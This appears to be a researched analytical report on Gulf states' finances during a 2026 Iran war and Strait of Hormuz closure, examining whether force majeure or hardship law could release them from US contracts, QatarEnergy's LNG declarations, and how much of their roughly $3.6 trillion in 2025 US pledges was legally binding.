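Real GDP can be a misleading guide to whether a government can afford its commitments, because it counts oil at constant prices and so leaves out the gain from higher prices. Saudi oil activity fell by 14.6 percent, but the budget does not show a comparable fall in revenue. The government expects revenue of 1.191 trillion riyals in 2026 and about 1.2 trillion in 2027, even though it forecasts growth of 10.9 percent in 2027. Non-tax revenue, most of it from oil, would slip from about 794 billion riyals to 788 billion. The finance ministry evidently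 expects lower prices to offset the increase in oil volumes in 2027.

Saudi Arabia still expects to finish 2026 with a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9 percent of GDP. The 2027 budget puts the deficit at 3.6 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*. About four-fifths of the improvement comes from lower spending. Utility subsidies will fall while the cost of financing the debt rises by 31 percent, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). These domestic cuts give the government good reason to scrutinize its foreign spending, even if its oil income has recovered.

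Saudi Arabia could still borrow. Deloitte's *MEcon* (2026) reported in May that the kingdom's first-quarter deficit was the highest in five years, but that the government had completed its borrowing plan for the year and Moody's had reaffirmed its credit rating. About nine-tenths of the government's debt has a fixed interest rate, so rising rates mainly affect new loans. The budget puts public debt at 35.9 percent of GDP by the end of 2027 and the government's central bank reserves at 399 billion riyals. Those reserves would cover a deficit the size of 2026's for about 19 months without any borrowing.

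A wealthy government can still run short of cash. It needs cash, often in dollars, to pay for imports, interest and weapons, and to defend a fixed exchange rate. But its wealth may be in buildings, private companies and stakes in unfinished projects, which can be hard to sell quickly. This helps explain why even the UAE, whose funds held trillions of dollars, could ask Washington about a dollar swap line.

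According to PISM, Emirati state funds manage $2.9 trillion, Kuwait's more than $1 trillion and Saudi Arabia's PIF over $925 billion. That is about $260,000 for each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents, $200,000 for each of Kuwait's 5 million and $26,000 for each of Saudi Arabia's 35 million. Qatar has about 3 million residents, and outside estimates put its state fund, QIA, above $500 billion, so its figure per resident is closer to Kuwait's than to Saudi Arabia's. PIF also has a large part of its money in Saudi megaprojects, such as the planned Red Sea city of Neom, and these would be very hard to sell quickly.

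Kuwait had the sharpest contrast between cash and wealth. Oil provides more than 90 percent of its government's revenue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz Strait fate*, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed most of the state's regular income. Losing sales of two million barrels a day at $70 a barrel for a full year would cost about $51 billion, or roughly 5 percent of its sovereign wealth fund. Kuwait could afford that loss if it could access the money, but Kuwaiti law restricts withdrawals from the savings it holds for future generations. Because of this restriction, the government came close to running out of cash when oil prices collapsed in 2020, although the fund was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. MEED's *Kuwait stands resilient amid regional tensions* (2026) credited strong financial buffers with helping the country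 through the first five months of the war.

The IMF identified six buffers for the Gulf, including financial reserves and alternative export routes, but thought that a long crisis could use them up, according to Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026). Azour gave the same warning in mid-October, citing the threat from renewed disruption, according to Fitzgerald's *IMF official says Iran war price shock buffers are narrowing* (2026). The IMF also warned that borrowing could become harder if interest rates rose further or investors lost faith in the productivity gains they expected from AI.

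Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil*, published in December 2026, argues that the war also has a longer-term cost, because it is speeding up the world's switch to electricity, which brings forward the fall in oil revenue, and straining the reserves meant to help the Gulf adapt. This gives governments a reason to spend more at home on new industries. It also gives them a reason to keep foreign assets, since dividends from abroad could later replace some of the oil income.

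### Which governments had a budget reason to cut

Kuwait had the strongest reason to bring cash home or stop making new investments, at least from spring until early autumn, because it had no other export route for its oil and depended on oil for almost all its revenue. However, it was not one of the three governments whose large investment promises to Trump in May 2025 dominated the headlines.

Qatar also had a strong reason to review its US investment pledges. Its income fell with the closure, and the damage at Ras Laffan could reduce its gas exports for years after a settlement. Its savings were large enough to prevent insolvency, but it could reasonably postpone investments abroad to pay for repairs, even if it had no wish to influence Washington.

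The war gave Saudi Arabia a weaker reason to cut foreign investment. Its income probably dipped in the summer and had recovered by October, and its deficits began before the war. If it did make cuts, expensive domestic projects and rising debt costs would also be part of the explanation. The UAE had the weakest reason of the four. It could export some oil through Fujairah and had by far the largest funds, although the damage to travel and trade may have hurt Dubai more than the oil figures show. It was therefore relatively easy for the UAE to promise to keep investing in the United States.

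These differences were much less clear in March. A government reviewing its contracts then could see that exports had stopped, but published forecasts still pointed only to slower growth. Budget pressure is a good explanation for why any of the four would check its contracts early. It explains actual cuts later in the year much better for Qatar and Kuwait than for the UAE.

Monthly data on government receipts in Kuwait and Qatar, and on each government's withdrawals from its sovereign wealth fund, would test this. A breakdown of the funds' assets by how quickly they could be sold would also help. If Qatar had plenty of cash and easily sold bonds throughout the closure but still stopped investing in the United States, lack of money would be a poor explanation.

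## Whether force majeure could release a Gulf state from a US contract

A Gulf government probably could not have used the war to get out of paying money it owed under an American contract. Even Kuwait and Qatar, which lost most of their export income for months, had enough savings abroad to keep paying. Gulf energy companies had a much stronger defence against their own customers, because they could not get their oil and gas out of the Gulf.

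### The usual tests

Courts and arbitrators start with the contract's wording. They usually ask whether the clause covers the event, whether the event caused the failure to perform, whether the party could reasonably have worked around it, and whether the party gave notice in time. Then they look at what relief the contract allows. *The Middle East Conflict* (Hakim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Paul Hastings, applies these questions to contracts affected by the Iran war.

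The event was the easiest part of a force majeure claim to prove in March 2026. Many clauses list war, hostilities and blockades, and Qatar and Kuwait could not control Iranian missiles. But many clauses also require that the event was unforeseeable when the parties signed, which makes it hard to rely on the war under a contract signed after 28 February. Hakim and colleagues think the later Houthi threat to the Red Sea might count as a separate unforeseen event, even under a contract signed in March.

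Causation is harder to prove, because under English law a party normally has to show that it would have performed but for the event. Hakim and colleagues cite *Classic Maritime v Limbungan*, a case about a company that had agreed to ship iron ore from Brazil. A dam burst in 2015 and stopped production at the mine, but the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the company was still liable, because it would not have shipped the ore even if the dam had held. A sovereign wealth fund that had decided before the war to invest less abroad would have the same difficulty.

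The party must also take reasonable steps to limit the damage. It may have to use another port or supplier if one is available, but it does not have to accept ruinous costs or put its staff in danger. The outcome of a dispute often depends on how much extra expense is reasonable.

Reed Smith warned on 12 March that many force majeure clauses set strict deadlines for giving notice, and that a party that misses one can lose its relief entirely. Government lawyers may therefore have been reading contracts in the first week of the war only to avoid missing a deadline. Law firms were telling companies across the region to review their contracts too, whether or not they wanted to leave them.

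A successful claim usually suspends the obligation while the event lasts. Some contracts also let one or both parties terminate if the disruption lasts longer than a fixed period, often several months. A Gulf state that proved force majeure in March might therefore have gained only a delay, though a war still going in December could have outlasted many of those periods.

### Why a shortage of money normally fails

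Courts distinguish between an event that stops a party from paying and one that leaves it with less money. Otherwise, every lender and seller would in effect be insuring the other side against bad times. In *Tandrin Aviation v Aero Toy Store* (2010), a buyer refused to take delivery of a business jet and blamed the collapse of world financial markets. The English High Court rejected the defence because the crisis had made the purchase harder to afford but had not prevented it.

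New York's highest court ruled similarly in *407 East 61st Garage v Savoy Fifth Avenue* (1968). A hotel that had closed because it was losing money wanted to end its agreement with the company that ran its garage. The court held that financial difficulty, even insolvency, does not excuse performance. A state with a budget deficit and hundreds of billions of dollars in foreign assets would have a weaker case than the hotel did.

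Many contracts exclude payment duties from the force majeure clause. The law of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial law and courts, does so by default. According to Reed Smith, Article 82 of its contract law excuses a party from performing when it faces an unforeseeable and unavoidable impediment, but does not excuse it from paying.

American investment funds are even better protected. Many are Delaware limited partnerships, and the state's partnership statute requires an investor to contribute the cash it promised even if it is unable to do so "because of death, disability or any other reason". The partnership agreement can make exceptions, but a Gulf fund would need to have negotiated one before it signed.

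### English and New York law

The outcome can depend on whether English, New York or Saudi law governs the contract. English law governs a large share of commercial contracts in the Gulf, and New York law is another common choice for contracts with American companies.

English law has no general doctrine of force majeure, so a party has a force majeure defence only if the contract includes a clause providing one. Courts pay close attention to the clause's verb. If the event must "prevent" performance, the party has to show that it could not perform, while a clause that covers events that "hinder" or "delay" performance is easier to satisfy.

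Frustration is a separate English doctrine that ends a contract when an event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. The standard example of its strictness is *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), in which a builder took 22 months instead of eight to finish 78 houses because it could not find enough workers. The House of Lords held that the contract still stood, although the job had become much more expensive. Because frustration ends the whole contract, it is poorly suited to a government that only wants to pay later. DLA Piper's *LNG disputes emerge after disruption at Ras Laffan, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that English courts have been reluctant to find frustration in energy contracts disrupted by politics.

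New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987), a roller rink could no longer get the liability insurance its lease required. The state's highest court held that a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance, and the clause in the lease did not mention insurance. New York courts also excuse performance under the separate doctrine of impossibility, but only when an unforeseeable event destroys the subject of the contract or makes performance objectively impossible. A clause that lists "war" would satisfy the requirement to include the event, but a Gulf investor would still have to explain how the war had prevented a payment.

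### The Gulf civil codes

The codes of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait give relief even if a contract has no force majeure clause. They excuse a party whose obligation has become impossible. A separate hardship rule applies when performance is possible but ruinously costly.

The UAE replaced its civil code during the war. The new code took effect on 1 June 2026, so the articles that lawyers cited in March and April no longer apply to new contracts. The article numbers below come from Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026) for the new UAE code, and from Chambers' *Force majeure or hardship when conflict disrupts contracts in the GCC* for the old code and the other three countries.

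| Law | Force majeure | Hardship | What a court can do about hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, old code | Article 273 | Article 249 | Reduce the obligation |
| UAE, new code | Article 236 | Article 224 | Reduce the obligation or end the contract |
| Saudi Arabia | Article 110 | Article 97 | Reduce the obligation if renegotiation fails |
| Qatar | Article 188 | Article 171(2) | Reduce the obligation |
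| Kuwait | Article 214 | Article 198 | Rebalance the obligation |

Under both the old and new UAE civil codes, a contract ends automatically when force majeure makes performance totally impossible. According to *The New UAE Civil Code*, by Randeniya, Bandara and colleagues, the old code let only the party that owed performance cancel a contract that had become partly or temporarily impossible to perform. The new code lets either party seek relief, including changes to the terms of a continuing contract.

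Lawyers give two accounts of when the United Arab Emirates' old civil code still applies. Hadef & Partners' *Facing force majeure, exceptional circumstances or not* applies it to events before 1 June, while Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) goes by the date of the contract. Article 4 of the new code, in the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), bars its application to earlier "facts and acts", which could support either view. A 2025 contract disrupted in March 2026 falls under the old code on either view. If the same contract met a new obstacle when fighting resumed in July, the code that governs it could depend on which view is taken.

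Saudi law also has a general rule, Article 294, that extinguishes an obligation when an outside event makes it impossible to perform (quoted in Curtis' *Legal Considerations for Projects in the Middle East*). Al Tamimi (2026), a law firm in the region, notes that the event does not have to affect everybody, only the party that must perform. Lost income still does not release a borrower from debt. *Law Update* (2026), a legal podcast, discussed whether borrowers could use the war to suspend payments under Saudi financing agreements and concluded that the war does not by itself cancel their obligations.

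Hardship looks more promising than force majeure for a government with budget problems, because it does not require performance to be impossible. But it does not let a party stop performing. DWF's *Force majeure, hardship and contractual relief in the GCC* describes it as a way to restore the balance of a contract while work continues. Under Saudi law, the debtor must try to renegotiate before a court steps in, and Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, notes that the court may reduce the obligation but not remove it. The debtor must also face serious loss from that particular obligation, so a government whose revenue has fallen for other reasons would have to show that the investment itself had become oppressive.

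In construction, the hardship rules are more likely to cost Gulf governments money than to save it. Under Article 829(3) of the new UAE code, a court can give a contractor more time or a higher price after exceptional events. Contractors facing higher wartime prices can use this provision against the ministries and state companies that hired them, unless their contracts exclude it.

The hardship rules in UAE and Saudi law are mandatory, so parties cannot waive them by contract. They would not usually help a Gulf fund in a New York or Delaware dispute, because the parties did not choose UAE or Saudi law. They might matter if the American side won outside Saudi Arabia and then tried to collect in Riyadh, where the fund could argue that enforcement would violate Saudi public policy. An American creditor could avoid that argument by pursuing the fund's commercial assets in the United States.

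### Duties between states

International law also uses the term force majeure, but for obligations that one state owes another, such as those in a treaty. Article 23 of the UN International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. Under the commission's commentary, an economic crisis that only makes performance more difficult is not enough.

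Article 25 covers necessity, a defence for a state that could have met its obligation but broke it to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The breach must be the only way to protect that interest, and the state must not have contributed to the situation. Argentina used this defence when foreign investors sued it under investment treaties after its financial collapse in 2001. The tribunal in *CMS v Argentina* (2005) rejected it, while the one in *LG&E v Argentina* (2006) accepted it for the worst period of the crisis.

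Neither rule governs an ordinary contract between a sovereign wealth fund and an American company. In 2007, Germany's Constitutional Court considered Argentina's argument that necessity let it stop paying private bondholders, and found no general rule of international law that allowed this. The Gulf governments' finances in 2026 were also far stronger than Argentina's in 2001. A promise that one government makes to another without a treaty or contract may create no legal duty that would need to be excused.

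### QatarEnergy's LNG contracts

QatarEnergy's declaration is the clearest wartime example of force majeure being used as intended. The company made it on 4 March, two days after LNG production stopped, according to Riviera's *LNG supply set to be interrupted for weeks*. At that stage the expected interruption was short.

Later strikes damaged two of QatarEnergy's 14 LNG production units. S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026) reported on 19 March that the company would therefore have to declare force majeure on some long-term contracts. QatarEnergy did so five days later, affecting customers including companies in Italy, Belgium, South Korea and China, according to Arab News' *QatarEnergy says it needs to declare force majeure on some LNG contracts* (2026). It now had two separate grounds for force majeure, because its plants were damaged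 and its tankers could not safely use the Strait of Hormuz. Even if the strait reopens, the damage could excuse QatarEnergy from some deliveries for years.

Reuters' *Shell declares force majeure to clients who buy Qatari LNG, sources say* (2026) reported on 11 March that Shell, the world's largest LNG trader, had in turn declared force majeure to its own clients. TotalEnergies and some Asian companies told their customers that they would not sell them Qatari LNG while the plants were shut. Such claims are less straightforward than Qatar's because a trader with gas from many countries may be able to send a different cargo. The result depends partly on whether the contract requires Qatari gas. Further along the supply chain, Asian plastics makers declared force majeure because they could not get naphtha, an oil product they use as a raw material.

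QatarEnergy kept extending its force majeure notices through the year. In July it sent extensions to several Asian buyers while chartering out tankers it could not use, according to Offshore Engineer's *QatarEnergy Prolongs LNG Force Majeure, Charters Out Tankers* (2026). In August the Indian importer Petronet said the declaration had affected 56 cargoes to India (Madhyamam's *ഖത്തർ എനർജി ഫോഴ്സ് മജൂർ; ഇന്ത്യയിലേക്കുള്ള 56 എൽ.എൻ.ജി ഷിപ്മെന്റുകളെ ബാധിച്ചെന്ന് പെട്രോനെറ്റ്* (2026)). Buyers in Bangladesh and Pakistan learned in September that they would have to wait until November. Qatar had exported 18 cargoes by the end of August, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026).

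The Italian utility Edison has published the most detailed figures. On 27 October it said that QatarEnergy would not deliver 38 cargoes due between April and the end of December, about 5 billion cubic metres of gas, according to LNG Industry's *Edison* (2026). Edison's contract is for 6.4 billion cubic metres a year, or 4.8 billion over nine months, so it was losing essentially all the gas it had ordered for that period. It had replaced 27 of the cargoes, but the replacements contained only 2.7 billion cubic metres, a little over half of the missing gas.

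QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said at the Doha Forum on 5 December that the company would keep extending force majeure periodically, depending on shipping through Hormuz, according to Kommersant's *Катар предупредил о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ* (2026). The declaration had by then lasted nine months.

A buyer could still challenge QatarEnergy's claim of force majeure. Energy Intelligence (2026) reported in March that some contracts for conflict areas exclude war from force majeure, leaving one party to bear the risk. By October it was also harder for QatarEnergy to argue that it was prevented from delivering, because more than half of Saudi crude exports were going through Hormuz. If oil tankers could make the trip, a buyer might ask why LNG tankers could not. QatarEnergy could reply that an LNG cargo needs a specialised ship whose owner and insurer will accept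 the danger, and that some oil exporters were sailing in secret. DLA Piper thinks the April ceasefire did not necessarily end force majeure, since a theoretical chance of passage is different from a real ability to deliver.

The public may never learn how tribunals answer these questions, because many LNG contracts require confidential arbitration of disputes. Lawyers interviewed for S&P Global's *Hormuz reopening unlikely to quickly unwind LNG supply backlog* (2026) expected disputes over claims and over which buyers should get the first cargoes after the strait reopens. They also said sellers normally have to make reasonable efforts to resume deliveries, and some contracts could run up to five years longer to make up for missed gas.

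QatarEnergy had the best force majeure claim in the Gulf and used it against buyers of its own gas, while taking on new obligations to buy American gas. In October the American company Cheniere agreed to supply it with LNG until 2054, and QatarEnergy signed another deal to buy American LNG from Woodside, an Australian company, according to Gnana (2026), in *QatarEnergy turns to US LNG with Woodside deal*.

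### An LNG cargo and a payment to a US fund

Much depends on the type of obligation. Suppose, for example, that in 2024 a Gulf energy company agreed to deliver an LNG cargo from inside the strait in April 2026. The cargo contains 3.5 million MMBtu (the standard unit for pricing gas) and would be worth about $63 million at the Asian price S&P Global gave for late May.

Suppose also that in 2024 a sovereign wealth fund from the same country committed $600 million to an American investment fund. The fund's manager requests the money in instalments, known as capital calls, and in April 2026 calls $60 million, due in ten working days. The two obligations are worth about the same, and both fall due while the strait is closed.

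| Test | LNG cargo | $60 million capital call |
|---|---|---|
| Covered event | War and the closure of Hormuz, unless the seller accepted that risk | War may be on the list, but the agreement probably does not excuse payment |
| Causation | The tanker cannot load and leave safely | Oil and gas income has fallen, but the bank can still send the money |
| Reasonable way round | No pipeline or other port for the LNG | Sell bonds, borrow, or sell the stake in the fund |
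| Notice | Prompt notice, with regular updates | Notice cannot create a right that is not in the agreement |
| Likely result | No damages for missing the delivery, though the seller may owe a cargo later | The payment is still due |

Only the energy company has a good defence. The sovereign fund could point to the same war and closed strait, but it would fail on causation because it has other ways to raise $60 million. For a fund the size of Kuwait's, even the full $600 million is less than 0.1 percent of its assets. Many fund agreements also let the manager charge a defaulting investor interest and take a large part of its stake.

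The sovereign fund does not owe the other $540 million until the manager calls it, and a manager who wants to keep an important investor can delay the call. The sovereign fund might get most of the relief it needs by asking for a delay, without invoking force majeure.

### The best case for a release

The strongest argument for a Gulf investor would be that it had the money but could not send it. This was plausible in March. Iranian drones had struck three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain on 1 March, and Hakim and colleagues report that the outages affected major banks and payment platforms. A clause covering any event that delays performance might then excuse a late payment. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024) could help if the other side suggested another way to pay. US sanctions threatened to delay dollar payments in that case, and the court held that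 a party relying on force majeure did not have to accept euros when the contract specified dollars. But the excuse would last only until the payment system worked again, and many sovereign funds have accounts in London or New York that an outage in Dubai would not affect.

A government order is a more lasting obstacle. A Gulf state could forbid its fund to send capital abroad, and the fund could then argue that it had no choice. The House of Lords accepted a similar defence in *Czarnikow v Rolimpex* in 1978, after Poland had banned sugar exports because of a poor harvest. The ban excused Poland's state sugar exporter because the exporter was legally and practically separate from the government. A fund chaired by the ruler or a senior minister would find it difficult to prove such separation. If the government had signed the contract itself, it would struggle to argue that its own order was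 beyond its control.

American precedent is less favorable to such orders. Costa Rica stopped its state-owned banks from repaying dollar loans in 1981, and the banks told a New York court that their government had forbidden payment. In *Allied Bank v Banco Credito Agricola* (1985), the federal appeals court ruled for the American lenders because the debts were payable in New York. If a Gulf government gave the same order in 2026, its fund could still be liable there.

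Some clauses may be broad enough to release a Gulf state. Sponsorship contracts are the best candidates among the commitments the official listed, since a sponsor may not owe its fee if the war stops the race or tournament. An investor that has agreed to buy a company but not yet closed the deal may also have a material adverse change clause, which lets a buyer withdraw if something serious happens before closing. These clauses usually concern damage to the company being bought, so a buyer could not rely on its own lost oil income. Hakim and colleagues add that many exclude events affecting a whole market or industry.

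### How a weak claim could help in negotiations

A government can benefit from the possibility of a force majeure case even if it would not win. An American company might prefer to give a Gulf investor another six months rather than spend years in arbitration against it. A fund manager also has to consider its next fund, since the same investor may be one of the few able to commit a very large sum. Asking for a delay fits both the budget and pressure explanations, because a government could want the extra time for its finances or want Washington to hear about the request.

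Reed Smith warns that asserting force majeure without a factual basis can lead to counterclaims and damage a party's reputation. A government that stops paying because of such a claim may also put itself in default. A cautious legal team would probably send a notice that reserves its rights, continue to pay, and open talks about timing. Hakim and colleagues expected many companies to send protective notices that would never become claims. If Gulf governments did the same, their review could have been serious without appearing in court records or investment figures.

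## How much of the promised money was legally binding

Gulf governments could delay most of the money they promised the United States in 2025 without a legal excuse, because no contract obliged them to pay it. The promises totaled about $3.6 trillion, while the largest identifiable contracts, for aircraft, weapons and stakes in two American entertainment companies, totaled roughly $170 billion. The deals for both stakes closed during the war.

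### Why the totals differ

Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion when Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025. In November its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, raised the figure to "almost $1 trillion", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025). Qatar signed an agreement in May 2025 to generate an "economic exchange" of at least $1.2 trillion. The UAE had already promised $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025, and the White House (2025) announced another $200 billion of Emirati deals when Trump visited Abu Dhabi.

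Most published totals are different combinations of these numbers. The $3.4 trillion in the table is a White House figure that Callen cites.

| Total | What it adds together (billions of dollars) | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "Over $2 trillion" | Saudi Arabia 600, Qatar 1,200, new UAE deals 200 | White House, May 2025 |
| $3.4 trillion | The same, plus the UAE's ten-year 1,400 | Callen |
| $3.6 trillion | Saudi Arabia 1,000, Qatar 1,200, UAE 1,400 | The three pledges after the Saudi increase |
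| $3.8 trillion | The same, plus the new UAE deals | Probably the "nearly $4 trillion" of September 2026 |

The lowest total leaves out the largest pledge, the UAE's $1.4 trillion framework, because the UAE made it before the trip. The higher totals may count some Emirati money twice. The White House described the $200 billion of deals as building on that framework, so at least some of them could be its first instalments.

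In June 2025, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some estimates of the trip's value were only around $730 billion. It said this was because many of the deals probably dated from the previous administration and others were non-binding. The $730 billion figure probably comes from adding up the deals the White House named. The itemised Saudi deals total $283 billion and the Qatari ones $243.5 billion, and adding the UAE's $200 billion gives about $726 billion.

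Two other totals are hard to reproduce. Trump's own figure for the trip had reached $7 trillion by 20 May, according to *Middle East investment promises balloon to $7 trillion* (Boak, 2025). CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* put the three countries' commitments at roughly $2.5 trillion and described them as "U.S.-linked technology investments", although the packages were full of airliners, missiles and construction work.

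### The $4 trillion headline

On 14 September 2026, the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV said in *War on Iran threatens Persian Gulf states’ $4 trillion commitments to US* that the war's cost might lead Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to put domestic spending ahead of nearly $4 trillion in commitments. It attributed this to a "report" that it did not name.

The origin of the story remains uncertain. Ahmed had written about the war's damage to the same three economies two weeks earlier and is a possible source, but nothing shows that PressTV relied on that article. The number had already appeared in March, when The National (2026) reported a count by the Peterson Institute for International Economics in which Gulf states accounted for $4 trillion of the $5 trillion that foreign governments had pledged since January 2025.

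The September figure was the total of everything the three governments had announced. No government had said it would cut that amount, and the story added no evidence that any had decided to cut anything. PressTV also had an obvious interest in showing that the war was costing Washington money.

### What the White House counted as investment

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia itemised less than half of the $600 billion. Half of the itemised money, nearly $142 billion, was for arms. Another $80 billion was technology spending "in both countries" by a group of mostly American companies, including Google, Oracle and Uber, so some of it would flow from the United States to Saudi Arabia. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, belonged to that group and also had a separate $20 billion entry, so the two figures may overlap. Only about $40 billion looks like Saudi investment in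 the United States: DataVolt's $20 billion, $5.8 billion from a medical-fluids company that planned a factory in Michigan, and three investment funds worth $14 billion.

Qatar's list had even less investment in it. The items in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Qatar add up to exactly $243.5 billion, the total Trump announced for signed "economic deals". That total therefore includes $38 billion from a statement of intent, which Reuters' *US, Qatar deals to generate $1.2 trillion in 'economic exchange'* (2025) said "could lead to" investments. It also includes up to $97 billion for 30 projects that the American engineering company Parsons had already won, and $8.5 billion for work already under way on Qatar's own gas expansion. The other $957 billion or so of the $1.2 trillion "economic exchange" was not tied to any named deal.

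The named Emirati deals with a dollar value total about $290 billion, but $181 billion of that is a forecast of how much a cloud-computing project would add to the UAE's own digital economy by 2033. Another $60 billion was for oil and gas production with the Abu Dhabi state oil company, presumably in Emirati fields. The clearest investment in the United States was a $4 billion aluminium smelter in Oklahoma.

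American companies may profit from these deals, and a Boeing order supports American jobs even if it isn't counted as investment. But a budget crisis affects exports and investment differently, because a government that cancels a purchase saves the whole price, while cancelling an investment also means giving up an asset it could later sell.

The law firm Steptoe reviewed each item in the US Commerce Department's worldwide total of $9.49 trillion in pledges. It classified at most $4.12 trillion as investment directed at the United States, and found only $217.7 billion of new spending tied to named projects. Within the $1.2 trillion attributed to Qatar, it identified an intention to invest $500 billion through the country's sovereign wealth fund. Outside estimates of the fund's total assets are not much higher than that.

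The UAE's pledge was just as large relative to its earlier investment. The promised $1.4 trillion over ten years averages $140 billion a year, four times the $35 billion of direct investment that the UAE had built up in the United States by 2023. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, noted that the UAE's economic output in 2024 was $537 billion and that it was unclear how much of the pledge would be new money.

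In March 2025 AGBI (2025), a Gulf business news site, reported that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority alone already had about half a trillion dollars in the United States. If the authority sold Treasury bonds and bought a stake in a power plant, the UAE could count the purchase towards its pledge, but Steptoe points out that such swaps do not bring the United States an equal amount of new capital. AGBI quoted the analyst Neil Quilliam, who thought the announcement was less about exact numbers than about showing that Abu Dhabi preferred Washington to Beijing, Moscow and Delhi.

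### From loose pledges to signed commitments

The table lists types of promise from the easiest to drop to the hardest. The order is approximate because the wording of an agreement matters more than its title.

| Type of promise | Example | What the Gulf side owed |
|---|---|---|
| General pledge | The Saudi increase from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion | Nothing that a court would enforce |
| Memorandum or statement of intent | Qatar's $38 billion statement on defence and Al Udeid Air Base | Usually no payment |
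| Framework agreement | The US-Saudi framework on critical minerals | Cooperation, with payment only under later contracts |
| Arms package | The $142 billion Saudi package | Payment only for the sales it later signed |
| Purchase order | Qatar Airways' order for up to 210 Boeing jets | A deposit, instalments and the balance on delivery |
| Fund commitment | Gulf money in Jared Kushner's Affinity Partners | Cash whenever the manager calls for it |
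| Signed equity commitment | The Gulf funds' $24 billion for Paramount | The full amount at closing |

Governments often announce several of these types together. Arab News' *The full list of Saudi-US deals clinched in Washington* described the results of the crown prince's November visit as "a series of agreements and memoranda of understanding". One of these, a memorandum on AI, mainly concerned Saudi access to American technology. In March 2026, the UAE's ambassador likewise called the $1.4 trillion both a "framework" and a "firm" commitment.

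The $142 billion Saudi arms package was less binding than it sounded when the White House called it a signed agreement. The White House also referred to "sales that we intend to complete", and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the White House gave no details of the agreements inside the package. In US government arms sales, a buyer becomes bound when it signs a letter of offer and acceptance for particular equipment. Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025) pointed out that the package was worth nearly double the kingdom's defence budget for that year.

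Trump announced a $110 billion Saudi arms deal in 2017, but by October 2018 the kingdom had signed letters for only about $14.5 billion. The Stimson Center expected the 2025 package to shrink too. Qatar's purchases were much smaller but firmer, because both governments had signed agreements for $1 billion of Raytheon counter-drone equipment and nearly $2 billion of General Atomics drones. After Iranian drones hit its gas plants, Qatar had little reason to give up either. The Washington Institute doubted in 2025 that US factories could deliver everything the Gulf states had ordered, so any delay might come from the American side.

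An aircraft order is a real contract, but airlines usually pay only a deposit at signing, then instalments as delivery approaches and the largest share when they collect the aircraft. The White House valued Qatar Airways' order for "up to" 210 jets at $96 billion, of which 160 jets were firm and 50 were options that the airline could let lapse. The price is also uncertain. Business Recorder's *US, Qatar deals to generate $1.2 trillion in 'economic exchange'* (2025) gave the $96 billion figure but linked to an earlier story that called the order a $200 billion deal. Abu Dhabi's Etihad made a $14.5 billion "commitment" to buy 28 Boeings, and in aviation that word often describes a stage before a firm order. AviLease, a Saudi leasing company that PIF owns, was to take $4.8 billion of smaller jets.

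An airline that carried fewer passengers because of the war would find it hard to claim force majeure against Boeing, for the same reason that the jet buyer in the *Tandrin* case lost in 2010. It would more likely ask for later delivery dates. Boeing might agree if another airline wanted the earlier ones, so these orders were easier to delay than to cancel.

Fund commitments are harder to escape. PIF, QIA and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had put billions of dollars into Affinity Partners, according to Fortune (2025). The three Saudi funds that the White House listed in May 2025 may not have had signed commitments. The White House said only that they had a "strong emphasis" on investing in the United States, and a fund can exist long before investors commit the full amount.

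### The $24 billion for Paramount

The Gulf states' commitments to fund Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery became binding later than most accounts in March 2026 assumed. Paramount launched a hostile bid in December 2025 with PIF, QIA and L'imad, a little-known Abu Dhabi company, among its backers. After Netflix, the rival bidder, withdrew, Paramount signed a merger agreement with Warner in late February, just before the war began.

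That agreement committed Paramount to buy the company, but the three Gulf funds had not yet signed their final commitments. The $24 billion figure was already known, but "the pen hadn't been put to paper yet", EnterpriseAM wrote in April, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. According to TheWrap's *Paramount Secures $24 Billion Commitment From Middle East Sovereign Wealth Funds*, PIF agreed to provide about $10 billion, which left nearly $14 billion for the other two funds. TheWrap's *Paramount Confirms Middle East Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment* reported that Paramount then confirmed all three investors in a filing with the US securities regulator.

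The funds could therefore still have tried to leave when the Financial Times published its story on 5 March. They had more freedom than the Reuters column suggested a week later, when it treated the deal as nearly done and compared leaving it to Elon Musk's attempt to escape his purchase of Twitter. Musk had already signed a merger agreement, whereas the funds did not sign until April, in the war's second month. They may have given Paramount earlier written undertakings, though, and withdrawing would have angered the Ellisons and probably Trump.

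All three states went ahead with a large unsigned commitment to a family close to Trump, which fits poorly with the pressure explanation. A threat to withdraw may have been weak, however. Larry Ellison, the father of Paramount's chief executive, had personally guaranteed more than $40 billion of the bid's equity in December, so the deal could probably have survived without Gulf money. The decision to go ahead also fits poorly with a strong form of the budget explanation, especially for Qatar, which had lost most of its gas income by then.

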